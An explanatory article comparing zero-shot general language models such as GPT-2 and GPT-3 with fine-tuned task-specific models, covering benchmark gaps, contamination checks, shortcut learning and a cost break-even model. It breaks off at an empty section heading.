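# Zero-Shot Generalist Models and Task-Specific Models: The Early Performance Gap and Why General Models Were Adopted Anyway

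## What are zero-shot generalists and task-specific models?

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds software for tasks involving human language, such as translating text, answering questions about it, and sorting it into categories. Until about 2018, researchers usually built a separate system for each task. Developers train a *task-specific model*, or specialist, on labelled examples of a single task. A *generalist model* performs many tasks, and the user states the task in a written instruction called a *prompt*. A trial is *zero-shot* when the prompt describes the task but gives no solved examples.

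In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a generalist model that could attempt almost any language task. It scored well below the task-specific models of the time on many standard tests, but general models still became the usual starting point for language software. They are also called *foundation models*, meaning broadly trained models that serve as the base for many applications.

### Two ways to sort a customer's message

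Suppose an online shop wants software that sorts incoming messages into ten topics, such as billing or late delivery.

One way is to have staff read a few thousand old messages and write the correct topic beside each. An engineer then trains a model on those pairs until it reproduces the staff's choices, and checks it on messages it wasn't trained on. The finished model only sorts messages for this shop. If the shop adds an eleventh topic, staff have to label examples of it and the engineer has to retrain the model.

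The other way needs no labels. Someone sends a general model a prompt containing the message, the list of ten topics, and a question about which topic fits. The model continues the text, ideally with the name of a topic. The same person can then use the same model to translate the message into Polish by changing the prompt.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes the difference in terms of probability. A single-task system estimates p(output | input), such as the probability of a topic given a message. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same message requires a different output for sorting than for translation. Both the task and the input can be written in ordinary language, so a prompted model receives the task as part of its input text.

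### Which methods change the weights

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights* or parameters. Training means adjusting them. Most of the adjusting happens long before the shop comes along, in *pre-training*, when a developer trains the network to predict parts of a large body of text from the rest. For OpenAI's first GPT model, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, looked for the weights Θ that make this sum as large as possible:

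L₁ = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is a token (a word or part of one) and k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses to predict it. The text needs no labeling because it already contains the next token.

*Fine-tuning* carries the training on with labelled examples. The sum now runs over the shop's labelled messages, and training raises the probability of the right topic y given the tokens x of the message:

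L₂ = Σ log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ)

The standard recipe came from Google, where *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) added a single output layer to a pre-trained network. To sort text into ten topics, that layer would need 7,680 new weights, compared with the 110 million already in the smaller version of BERT. Fine-tuning then changes all the weights, so each task ends up with its own copy of the model. This takes little computing. Starting from the pre-trained weights, anyone could reproduce every result in the paper in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a Google processor for neural networks. But fine-tuning can require many labeled examples. The training sets in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, ranged from 2,500 examples to 392,000.

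Prompting leaves the weights as they were. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, fixed the vocabulary that most later work uses. Applied to the shop, it comes out like this:

| Method | What the shop supplies | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of labelled messages or more | Yes |
| Few-shot prompting | Some sorted messages inside the prompt, typically 10 to 100 | No |
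| One-shot prompting | An instruction and one sorted message | No |
| Zero-shot prompting | An instruction only | No |

GPT-3 was limited to about 100 examples because its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens.

Brown and colleagues use *in-context learning* to mean that a model adapts to a task using what is in its prompt. The model loses whatever it picks up this way if the next prompt doesn't include the examples. They left open whether "learning" is the right word, since a model that sorts messages well after thirty examples may have worked out a new task or recognised one that appeared many times in its pre-training data. The distinction needn't matter to the shop, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on a truly unfamiliar task.

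Zero-shot prompting is the most convenient of these settings and also the hardest. An instruction often doesn't specify the form of the answer, and Brown and colleagues call the setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, for people as well as machines. A model that replies "refunds" when the shop's list has "returns" has understood the message but is marked wrong. Part of any zero-shot deficit comes from such mismatches, which a few examples in the prompt can fix.

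### How researchers score the models

Accuracy is the share of test items a system gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of what the system returned was correct) and recall (how much of the correct material it returned). BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short.

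Question-answering tests apply F1 to words. *Conversational Question Answering* (2021) describes how CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, uses F1 to measure the word overlap between the system's answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "red bicycle" and the system answers "old red bicycle", precision is two thirds, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, which researchers usually write as 80. A sensible answer can score badly if its words differ from the reference.

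The best published score on a test at a given date is the *state of the art*. The *performance gap* is the specialist's score minus the generalist's on the same test. It is easy to read, but it ignores how far guessing would get. Say a specialist sorts 90% of messages correctly and a generalist 70%. With ten equally common topics, guessing yields 10%. If the task is only to tell complaints from other messages, half of each, guessing yields 50%. The gap is 20 points both times. A *normalised score* separates the two cases by dividing the generalist's gain over chance by the specialist's:

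normalised score = (generalist − chance) / (specialist − chance)

That gives 0.75 for the ten topics and 0.5 for the complaints, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means parity. "Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training", which introduced the first GPT, used a similar scale for its early zero-shot trials.

### General training and prompting are separate matters

Comparisons of generalists and specialists tend to confuse the difference between broad and narrow training with the difference between prompting and fine-tuning a model. A model can be trained very broadly and then fine-tuned into a specialist, and by 2020 most specialists were made this way.

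The fine-tuned versions of T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights, are clear examples of task-specific models. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes pre-training T5 on about 750 gigabytes of English web text and then fine-tuning it separately for each task. Every input began with a short label such as "translate English to German:". The model had already trained on a large set of example translations with that same label, even though the label looks like a prompt, and its exact wording had little effect.

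The same researchers measured how much pre-training contributed by fine-tuning one 220-million-weight design on each task, with and without it. The average GLUE score was 83.28 with pre-training and 66.22 without. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, exact matches fell from 80.88% to 50.31% without pre-training. English-to-French translation barely changed, from 39.82 to 39.77 BLEU, because that task had so much labelled data that pre-training had little to add. In the experiment on the first GPT, removing pre-training lowered the average over eight tasks from 74.7 to 59.9. Much of the task-specific models' high performance therefore came from general training, especially where labelled data was scarce.

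Some of the record-holding systems that Brown and colleagues compared with GPT-3 in 2020 were themselves general models, fine-tuned for a single task. They included a BERT-based system for choosing story endings and a fine-tuned T5 for resolving ambiguous pronouns. *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019), from the Chinese company ZhuiYi, reports 90.4 F1 on CoQA for a single model made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with much longer pre-training. GPT-3 could also be fine-tuned, but Brown and colleagues left that for later work because they wanted to study performance without task-specific training. The boundary between generalist and task-specific models became even less clear when developers took up *instruction tuning*, which fine-tunes one model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow new ones.

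The shop's labelling project would probably have started from BERT. The resulting model would be a specialist because its last stage of training covered only one task.

### From separate designs to GPT-2

Before 2018, only part of each system received general training. Researchers derived word vectors, lists of numbers that place similar words close together, from unlabelled text, and later used the internal states of larger networks in the same way. They fed these into a network whose design depended on the task, so a translation system and a question-answering system had different architectures as well as different weights.

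The first GPT removed most of that custom design in 2018. OpenAI pre-trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each task, with the inputs rewritten as continuous strings of text. It beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tests, including results from architectures designed for the task. BERT followed that October. It was pre-trained to predict a hidden 15% of tokens from the words on both sides, whereas GPT used only the words before. BERT set records on eleven tasks and raised the GLUE score from GPT's 72.8 to 80.5. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning was now the usual way to build a task-specific model.

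The first GPT paper also includes a small experiment without any fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores with this and a few similar methods rose steadily as pre-training went on, so learning to predict text seemed to give the model some ability at other tasks.

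GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a much larger trial of that idea. It had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. Radford and colleagues described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They argued that web text contains many examples of completed tasks, such as a French phrase beside its English translation, and that a model that predicts such text well enough has to do the tasks too.

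GPT-2 set records on 7 of 8 text prediction datasets without training on any of them, but it did far worse on practical tasks such as summarisation and translation. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that it fell short of specialised systems, and the GPT-2 paper called its zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2's summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It scored 5 BLEU when translating English to French, although its training data contained only about 10 megabytes of French.

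GPT-2's most encouraging result was 55 F1 on CoQA. *CoQA* (2018) describes a test of about 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations, based on passages from seven domains. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four original baseline systems without training on any of those questions. There are two reasons to discount the score a little. GPT-2 often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage. There was also some *contamination*, the presence of test material in the training data. About 15% of the news passages were already in GPT-2's training text, though none of the questions or answers were. Radford and colleagues estimated that this overlap raised the score by 0.5 to 1 F1 point.

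How far GPT-2's score of 55 on CoQA fell behind the best systems depends on the date of the comparison. The best system in the original CoQA study scored 65.1, about ten points higher, and people scored 88.8, according to *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020). But fine-tuned models based on BERT were already close to the human score when GPT-2 appeared, and by 2020 the record was 90.7. Brown and colleagues therefore put GPT-2 more than 35 points behind the state of the art. Task-specific models, by then built on general pre-training, had gained about 25 points in two years.

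GPT-2 did worse on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that it had to answer from its weights alone. It got 4.1% right, while systems that could search documents for the answer got 30% to 50%. The prompt included a few solved examples, so by later definitions this was a few-shot result. The lack of documents explains part of the gap. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and counted 17 of his answers as correct.

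OpenAI stayed interested because larger models did better. The smallest GPT-2 model correctly answered no more than 1% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, and the largest answered 5.3 times as many. GPT-3 took the same approach with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

In early 2020, though, a shop choosing by test scores would have labelled its messages and fine-tuned BERT on them. Five years later, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about machine vision, treated it as settled that prompting had replaced task-specific training in language processing. Why did prompting spread even though it had scored lower?

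## How far behind task-specific models was GPT-3, and was the comparison fair?

How far GPT-3 trailed task-specific models depended heavily on the test. With some solved examples in its prompt, it scored 53 points below the best task-specific model on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, and 6 points below on CoQA, which consists of conversational questions. It set new records on a handful of other tests. Without solved examples, it usually did worse, sometimes much worse.

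### How OpenAI ran the comparison

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered archive of web pages. They then ran the model on more than two dozen tests zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot, without changing its weights. They listed each score beside the best published result they knew of, which usually came from a model fine-tuned on that test's training set.

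A model that only continues text needs some help to sit a multiple-choice exam. The researchers put each option in turn after the question, computed how probable the model made it (per token, so that long options weren't at a disadvantage), and counted the most probable option as the answer. On three tests they got better results from a ratio:

P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

Some options are common phrases that are likely to follow almost any text. Dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:" corrects for this. For tests that required a free-form answer, GPT-3 generated text and the researchers scored it with the test's usual measure.

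The researchers drew the solved examples at random from each test's training set. Many tests also have a development set, a batch of labelled questions for making design choices. Where they could, they tried a few numbers of examples on this set and used the best number on the real test.

Here are sixteen of the results, ordered by the few-shot gap. A negative gap means that GPT-3 led.

| Test | Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Best published | Few-shot gap |
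|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a passage | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 | 52.6 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exams | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 43.2 |
| QuAC | Student's questions, answered from a passage | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 | 30.1 |
| ARC Challenge | Hard school science questions | 51.4 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 27.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Finding answers in Wikipedia passages | 59.5 | 69.8 | 93.0 | 23.2 |
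| OpenBookQA | Elementary science with common sense | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 21.8 |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | – | 71.8 | 89.0 | 17.2 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 | 14.6 |
| Winogrande | Resolving an ambiguous reference | 70.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 | 6.3 |
| CoQA | Conversational questions about a passage | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 5.7 |
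| StoryCloze | Choosing a story's last sentence | 83.2 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 4.1 |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 14.4 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 4.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 | −3.2 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 81.0 | 82.8 | 79.4 | −3.4 |
| LAMBADA | Supplying a passage's last word | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 | −18.4 |

The scores for DROP, QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and CoQA are F1. SuperGLUE's average combines several measures, and the rest are percentages of correct answers. SuperGLUE has no zero-shot entry because the researchers submitted only few-shot answers to its official test.

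Across the fifteen of these tests that have both a zero-shot and a few-shot score, GPT-3's median gap was 27 points zero-shot and 7 points few-shot. These medians are only a rough guide, since the table leaves out many tests and mixes different measures, but they show how much a verdict on GPT-3 depends on whether it was given solved examples. The gap shrank most on WebQuestions, from 31 points with an instruction alone to 4 with solved examples. On the science and English exams, solved examples made almost no difference.

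GPT-3's biggest win, on LAMBADA, was over another generalist: Turing-NLG, a Microsoft language model with 17 billion weights, held the previous record. LAMBADA had no labelled training set, so there was little to train a specialist on. TriviaQA is better evidence that GPT-3 could compete with specialists. The record holder there was RAG, a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents for the answer. GPT-3 had no documents to search, yet it matched RAG's score of 68.0 when given one solved example. Even its zero-shot score beat those of two fine-tuned versions of T5, which scored 50.1 and 60.5 and also had to answer from their weights alone.

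In translation, GPT-3 came much closer to supervised systems when working into English than out of it. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 39.5 BLEU from Romanian into English, almost level with the best supervised system at 39.9, but from English into Romanian it scored 21.0 against the best supervised system's 38.5. From French into English it beat the best supervised score the researchers could find, 39.2 to 35.0, but they suspected that stronger systems existed and didn't claim a record.

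### Correcting for guesswork

Each Winogrande question has two options, so chance is 50%. GPT-3's normalised scores there, its gains over chance as a share of the specialist's, were:

few-shot: (77.7 − 50) / (84.6 − 50) = 0.80

zero-shot: (70.2 − 50) / (84.6 − 50) = 0.58

Solved examples thus took GPT-3 from a little over half of the specialist's advance on guessing to four fifths of it.

The result was very different on WiC, one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and half the answers are yes. The best fine-tuned model scored 76.1%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% after seeing 32 solved examples, a normalised score of −0.02, which is about the same as random guessing.

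GPT-3 trailed the specialist model by 26.7 points on WiC and 27.0 on the ARC Challenge questions, but on WiC it did no better than chance. The ARC questions generally have four options, so chance is about 25% and GPT-3's normalised score was 0.50, meaning it beat chance by half as much as the specialist did. Its normalised score was 0.34 on RACE-h, which also has four options, and 0.90 on HellaSwag. When the model has to write its own answer, guessing earns close to nothing, so the normalised score is roughly GPT-3's score divided by the specialist's, which gives 0.41 for DROP and 0.94 for CoQA.

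A normalised score can also look good because the specialist model does badly. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using questions that people wrote over three rounds to fool the models of the day. There are three possible labels, so guessing would score about 33%. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 36.8% in the first round, where the record was 73.8%, and 40.2% in the third, where the record was 48.3%. Its normalised score rose from 0.09 to 0.46, mostly because the record was 25.5 points lower.

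### Why the specialists led

A model trained on thousands of labelled examples learns how to do the task and which form of answer the test's creators prefer, while a zero-shot model has to infer that form without examples.

GPT-3's results suggest that showing the model the expected output mattered a good deal. When the prompt only described the task, GPT-3 scored 19.9 BLEU translating from Romanian into English. Adding one sample translation raised the score to 38.6. One example is too little to teach a model Romanian, so the ability must already have been in the weights, and the example must have shown what sort of output to produce. Brown and colleagues suspected a similar problem on WebQuestions, where the questions or the style of the answers may have been unlike most of GPT-3's training text.

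LAMBADA is a cleaner case. The right answer is always the last word of a sentence, but the test's original format doesn't indicate this, so an ordinary language model gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Rewriting the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and putting several completed blanks in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. Using only one completed blank lowered it from 76.2% to 72.5%, perhaps because one example wasn't enough to make the pattern clear.

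Some task-specific models also had components designed for their task. The best systems on DROP, where GPT-3 lost most heavily, combined neural networks with symbolic components. GPT-3's score of 36.5 still beat the fine-tuned BERT model from the original DROP paper, so it would have been respectable when the test came out. GPT-3 did worse against early systems on QuAC, where the answers are passages that a human "teacher" selected in reply to a "student". It scored 13 points below an early baseline built on ELMo, a 2018 network that supplied word representations to task-specific models.

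Unfamiliar formats can't explain the whole gap. On RACE-h, the prompt includes the answer options, and the scoring method doesn't require the model to write anything. GPT-3 still missed more than half the questions, even with solved examples, which raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points.

GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two pieces of text. Besides WiC and ANLI, it struggled with RTE, a SuperGLUE task on whether one sentence implies another, where it scored 69.0% against a record of 92.5%. The wording of the prompt probably didn't cause the failure on WiC, because the researchers tried several phrasings and none worked well. GPT-3 came much closer to the record on COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, where it scored 92.0% against 94.8%. Its SuperGLUE average of 71.8 includes both the RTE and COPA scores.

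Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 may have lagged on some tasks because it processes text from left to right. While processing the first of two sentences, it can't use the second, but bidirectional models such as BERT can. This might help them compare two texts, as in WiC and ANLI, or reread a long passage before giving a short answer, as in QuAC and RACE.

The GPT-3 paper didn't test this conjecture, since all eight of its models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, read text in one direction only. The evidence for the idea came from earlier fine-tuning experiments, including those on T5, in which bidirectional designs had done better. Researchers later fine-tuned far smaller bidirectional models on 32 examples per SuperGLUE task and beat GPT-3's average, but fine-tuning updated those models' weights, while GPT-3's stayed fixed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of direction.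 A one-directional design also doesn't seem to rule such tasks out altogether, because the largest GPT-3 model rose above chance in the third round of ANLI, though the smaller ones stayed at chance.

The researchers suggested that GPT-3 translated poorly into Romanian because it reused GPT-2's method of splitting text into tokens, which OpenAI had developed for text that was almost entirely English. They didn't test this explanation either.

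### What counted against GPT-3

GPT-3 and the fine-tuned models used very different amounts of labelled data. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 had 32 solved examples per task in its prompt, or 256 across the eight tasks, while the baseline, a fine-tuned BERT-Large, had trained on about 125,000. GPT-3 still had the higher average, 71.8 to 69.0, and scored higher on four of the eight tasks. It needed fewer than eight examples per task to pull ahead. A stronger version of BERT had trained on two other datasets first, for 630,000 examples in all. Its improvement over BERT-Large was about the same as GPT-3's improvement from one example per task to eight.

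The "best published" column is also harder to match than it looks, because it takes the top score on each test, whichever system achieved it. No specialist had to do well on all sixteen tests, and the top score on QuAC came from an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined. These scores were also the best of many attempts by many teams, whereas GPT-3 was one model from one training run.

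The GPT-3 researchers put little work into finding the best wording for their prompts, apart from a few cases such as WiC, whereas developers of task-specific models routinely adjust their training settings to suit a test. A low score for GPT-3 therefore shows how it did with one plausible prompt, and the same model might have scored higher with a better one.

Some tests also put GPT-3 under stricter rules. The records on Natural Questions and WebQuestions belonged to RAG, which could search documents, while GPT-3 could not. On Natural Questions, few-shot GPT-3 trailed RAG by 14.6 points, but it trailed a fine-tuned T5 that also had no documents by only 6.7, or by 4.6 when T5 had no extra pre-training for question answering. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 beat the T5 without that extra pre-training by 4 points.

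### What counted in its favour

GPT-3 was enormous. It had about 490 times as many weights as BERT-Large and 16 times as many as the largest T5. A language model of its kind takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every training token: two to make a prediction, and twice that again to work out how to correct the weights. So training GPT-3 took about

6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

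Brown and colleagues convert this to 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. BERT-Large took about 6 petaflop/s-days to train, and the largest T5 took about 380.

On some tests, a far smaller task-specific model did about as well as GPT-3. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 79% on Winogrande, slightly above GPT-3's few-shot 77.7%. On HellaSwag, a fine-tuned language model with 1.5 billion weights scored 75.4%, while GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many, scored 79.3%. The case for prompting looks much weaker when models are compared by size than when they are compared by the number of labelled examples they need.

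The natural control would have been to fine-tune GPT-3 and compare it with the prompted version. The researchers left that for later, so their results can't separate the performance lost by not fine-tuning from the performance gained by having more weights. If fine-tuning would have raised GPT-3's scores as it had raised those of smaller models, then prompting GPT-3 instead of fine-tuning it lowered its scores by more than the gaps in the table.

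The figure of 32 examples also slightly understates how much labelled data was used. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers drew a new set of 32 for every question, so they used many more over the whole test. The model still saw only 32 examples per question, but its score averaged out lucky and unlucky draws, so a user with one fixed set might do better or worse. Choosing the number of examples on a development set also used labelled data that someone with only a handful of examples wouldn't have.

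### Test questions in the training data

GPT-3 was trained on so much of the web that its training data was bound to include some test material. The researchers tried to remove overlaps beforehand, but a bug made their filter miss many of them, particularly in long documents such as books. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured afterwards how the remaining overlap affected the results.

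For ordinary language tests, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" flagged any item that shared a run of 8 to 13 words, depending on the test, with the training text. It then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining clean items with its score on all items. If the model had memorised answers, the clean score should be lower.

A quarter of the tests had more than half their items flagged for possible overlap with the training data, yet most scores hardly changed when those items were removed. GPT-3 scored 71.3% on the clean TriviaQA items and 71.2% on the full set. LAMBADA was substantially contaminated, but GPT-3 scored 86.0% on its clean items and 86.4% on the full set, so that record stands. The researchers flagged over 90% of the items in DROP, QuAC and SQuAD 2.0. In every overlap they inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions and answers, and the prompt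 supplies the passage anyway.

The win on PIQA is in doubt because some of the web pages that the test's writers had drawn on were in GPT-3's training data. The contamination check flagged 29% of the questions. GPT-3 answered 89.9% of these correctly and 79.3% of the clean ones. The specialist it beat had scored 79.4% on the whole test, so GPT-3 no longer wins if only its score on the clean questions counts. But the flagged questions may have been easier, in which case the specialist's score would also drop on the clean ones. A version of GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the weights, and much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, which suggests but doesn't prove that the flagged questions were easier.

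On the original Winograd test, an older and easier relative of Winogrande, the researchers found 132 of the 273 questions in the training data in a different format. GPT-3 scored 88.6% on the full test and 86.2% on the questions that were not in the training data, while the fine-tuned record was 90.1%. The researchers left out several other tests because the training data contained almost all of them.

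This check searches for matching words, so it misses paraphrased questions, and the clean items may be easier or harder than the rest for unrelated reasons. Still, leaked answers would raise GPT-3's scores, so they might account for a narrow win but can't explain why it was 43 points behind on RACE-h.

### What a specialist's score measures

The comparison so far assumes that the task-specific models' scores reflect their real ability. Brown and colleagues argued that those scores may exaggerate it, because a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can pick up accidental patterns in them. Suppose nearly every late-delivery message in the online shop's training data names the same courier. The model could score very well on other messages from the same batch by looking for the courier's name, then fail when the shop changes couriers.

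*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed BERT doing something of this kind in natural language inference, which involves deciding whether a first sentence implies a second. The standard training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 labelled pairs. In 2,419 of these, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, and 2,158 of those are labelled "implied". A model could therefore ignore word order, always answer "implied" for such pairs, and be right 89% of the time.

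The researchers built a test called HANS to see whether models did this. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from fixed templates. Every pair has the overlap, but the first sentence implies the second in only half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The templates cover three shortcuts: trusting any overlap of words, any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, or any complete grammatical unit within it.

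They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS it got this:

| Shortcut | Correct when the shortcut works | Correct when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap of words | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. The six results average 55%, while crowd workers got 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers were about equally accurate on both halves of the test, whereas BERT almost always answered "implied". When the two sentences differed only in having subject and object swapped, BERT was wrong every time.

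BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since other research had found that the same pre-trained model handles grammar that depends on this distinction. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mostly to MNLI, which had too few training examples that required it. When they added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on all six groups and its MNLI score stayed at 84%.

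The repair only partly carried over to new kinds of sentences. When the researchers repeated it with some sentence types withheld from training, BERT's accuracy rose from 18% to 84% on one withheld type, sentences with relative clauses such as "the banker who the tourists saw", but stayed at 0% on withheld passive sentences. On a separate set of comparisons between two things, extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Developers can train a shortcut away if they know about it, but they can't detect it from a good score on the original test.

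This casts doubt on the specialists' lead but doesn't show that GPT-3 was any better. Half of HANS deliberately consists of cases that are uncommon in ordinary text, so BERT's 84% remains a fair estimate for sentences like those in MNLI. The experiment also used a much smaller model than many of the record holders of 2020. Brown and colleagues didn't report a HANS score for GPT-3. They expected zero-shot prompting to avoid relying on accidental patterns unless these were common throughout the pre-training text. That is plausible, but on the related RTE task GPT-3 scored slightly below fine-tuned BERT-Large.

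### "A disappointing paper"

Some readers weren't impressed, including nostalgebraist (2020), who worked in language processing and was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2. In *GPT-3*, a blog post from late May whose full title called the paper disappointing, nostalgebraist presented GPT-3 as a bigger GPT-2 and argued that its results on standard tests were neither very good nor very informative. GPT-3 "does okay with its dominant hand tied behind its back", nostalgebraist wrote of its results on SuperGLUE, a harder test created because models like BERT had made its predecessor too easy.

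The more interesting complaint was about learning from examples. If GPT-3 were picking up new tasks from its prompt, more examples should keep helping. nostalgebraist pointed to the graph of SuperGLUE scores, which rises with the first example and looks fairly flat after that. Brown and colleagues described the same graph as steady improvement. On the development set, going from one example to 32 raised the average from 68.9 to 73.2, a real but small gain for 31 more examples.

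The post made the same point about arithmetic, where the researchers had put 50 solved sums in the prompt. Anyone who can add doesn't need 50 examples to see that a sum is wanted, and it's hard to see what the fiftieth adds. The scores for adding two-digit numbers support this, at 76.9% with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with fifty. Later examples did help on harder sums. Overall, the results fit the view that a prompt mostly indicates which of its existing abilities the model should use, which makes "few-shot learning" a slightly misleading name.

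nostalgebraist thought the paper had neglected a better experiment. The researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked for sentences using them, a task that psychologists set for children and that earlier language models had struggled with. The published sentences were all at least plausible. But there were only a few of them, with no score and no comparison between models, while some forty more conventional tests got the full treatment.

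Many readers disagreed in the discussion below the post. One objected that a prompted model uses far less labelled data and doesn't require a separate trained model for every task, so equal scores wouldn't mean equal value. Another thought the trend was the important result, because several abilities had appeared only in the largest model and a still larger one might close gaps that looked permanent. nostalgebraist replied that many of those jumps could be noise and that scores on tasks such as WiC had levelled off well short of the specialists, but results from one set of models couldn't settle the argument.

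In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, and still thought that matching BERT with 175 billion weights looked like "an inadvertent argument against prompting as a technique". But nostalgebraist withdrew the claim that the paper was about as dull as such a paper could be, since it was worth finding out what happened at that size even if the answer was nothing new. nostalgebraist also admitted misjudging OpenAI's intentions, having assumed that few-shot prompting was a way of studying the model because obviously no one would use it for practical work. It was a surprise when OpenAI released GPT-3 as a service for developers to use in that way.

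## When is a less accurate general model the cheaper choice?

A general model that makes twice as many mistakes as a specialist can still be cheaper to use. It costs little to set up, while a specialist needs labelled data and training before it can sort any messages. The specialist then costs less per message and makes fewer mistakes, so its savings cover the higher setup cost once it has sorted enough messages.

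### The break-even point

Suppose the online shop expects to sort N messages over the life of its software, and each message takes one call to the model. These are the quantities it needs, with values invented for illustration:

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Specialist's set-up cost: labels, training and upkeep | $5,000 |
| f | Generalist's set-up cost: writing and testing a prompt | $200 |
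| c_s | Specialist's cost per call | $0.0001 |
| c_g | Generalist's cost per call | $0.002 |
| e_s | Specialist's error rate | 10% |
| e_g | Generalist's error rate | 20% |
| L | Loss from each error | $0.05 |

The total costs are:

specialist: F + N(c_s + L × e_s)

generalist: f + N(c_g + L × e_g)

Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the break-even number of calls, N*:

N* = (F − f) / [(c_g − c_s) + L(e_g − e_s)]

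The numerator is the shop's upfront saving from choosing the generalist. The denominator is the generalist's extra cost per call from its higher price and more frequent errors. If the denominator is positive, the generalist is cheaper below N* calls and more expensive above that. If it is zero or negative, the generalist is cheaper at any volume, provided it also costs less to set up.

With the values in the table:

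N* = 4,800 / (0.0019 + 0.005) ≈ 696,000 calls

At 1,000 messages a day, the shop would take nearly two years to get there. Errors account for $0.005 of the $0.0069 that the generalist loses per call, which limits how much a lower price can help:

| Change to the example | Break-even calls |
|---|---|
| None | 696,000 |
| Generalist's price falls tenfold | 941,000 |
| Generalist's calls become free | 980,000 |
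| Accuracy gap halves | 1.09 million |
| Price falls tenfold and accuracy gap halves | 1.85 million |
| Each error costs $1 | 47,000 |
| Errors cost nothing | 2.53 million |

Halving the accuracy gap lowers the generalist's total cost more than making its calls free. The loss per error matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. A misfiled message may waste a few seconds of an employee's time, while a wrongly rejected insurance claim could cost thousands of dollars.

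The formula treats upkeep as a single sum, which makes a specialist look cheaper than it is when its task keeps changing. At 1,000 messages a day, the specialist saves the shop about $2,500 a year in running costs and errors. If the shop has to spend more than that each year on relabelling and retraining to handle new topics, it never recovers the specialist's set-up cost.

The generalist also has a set-up cost, because the shop has to label some messages to measure how often the model is wrong. If it gets 20% of 200 test messages wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points each way. Even if the shop knows everything else exactly, its break-even point could then be anywhere from 500,000 to 1.2 million calls. A test this small is enough to rule out a very inaccurate prompt, but it can't show which model is cheaper when their costs are close.

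### Why many small tasks favour one general model

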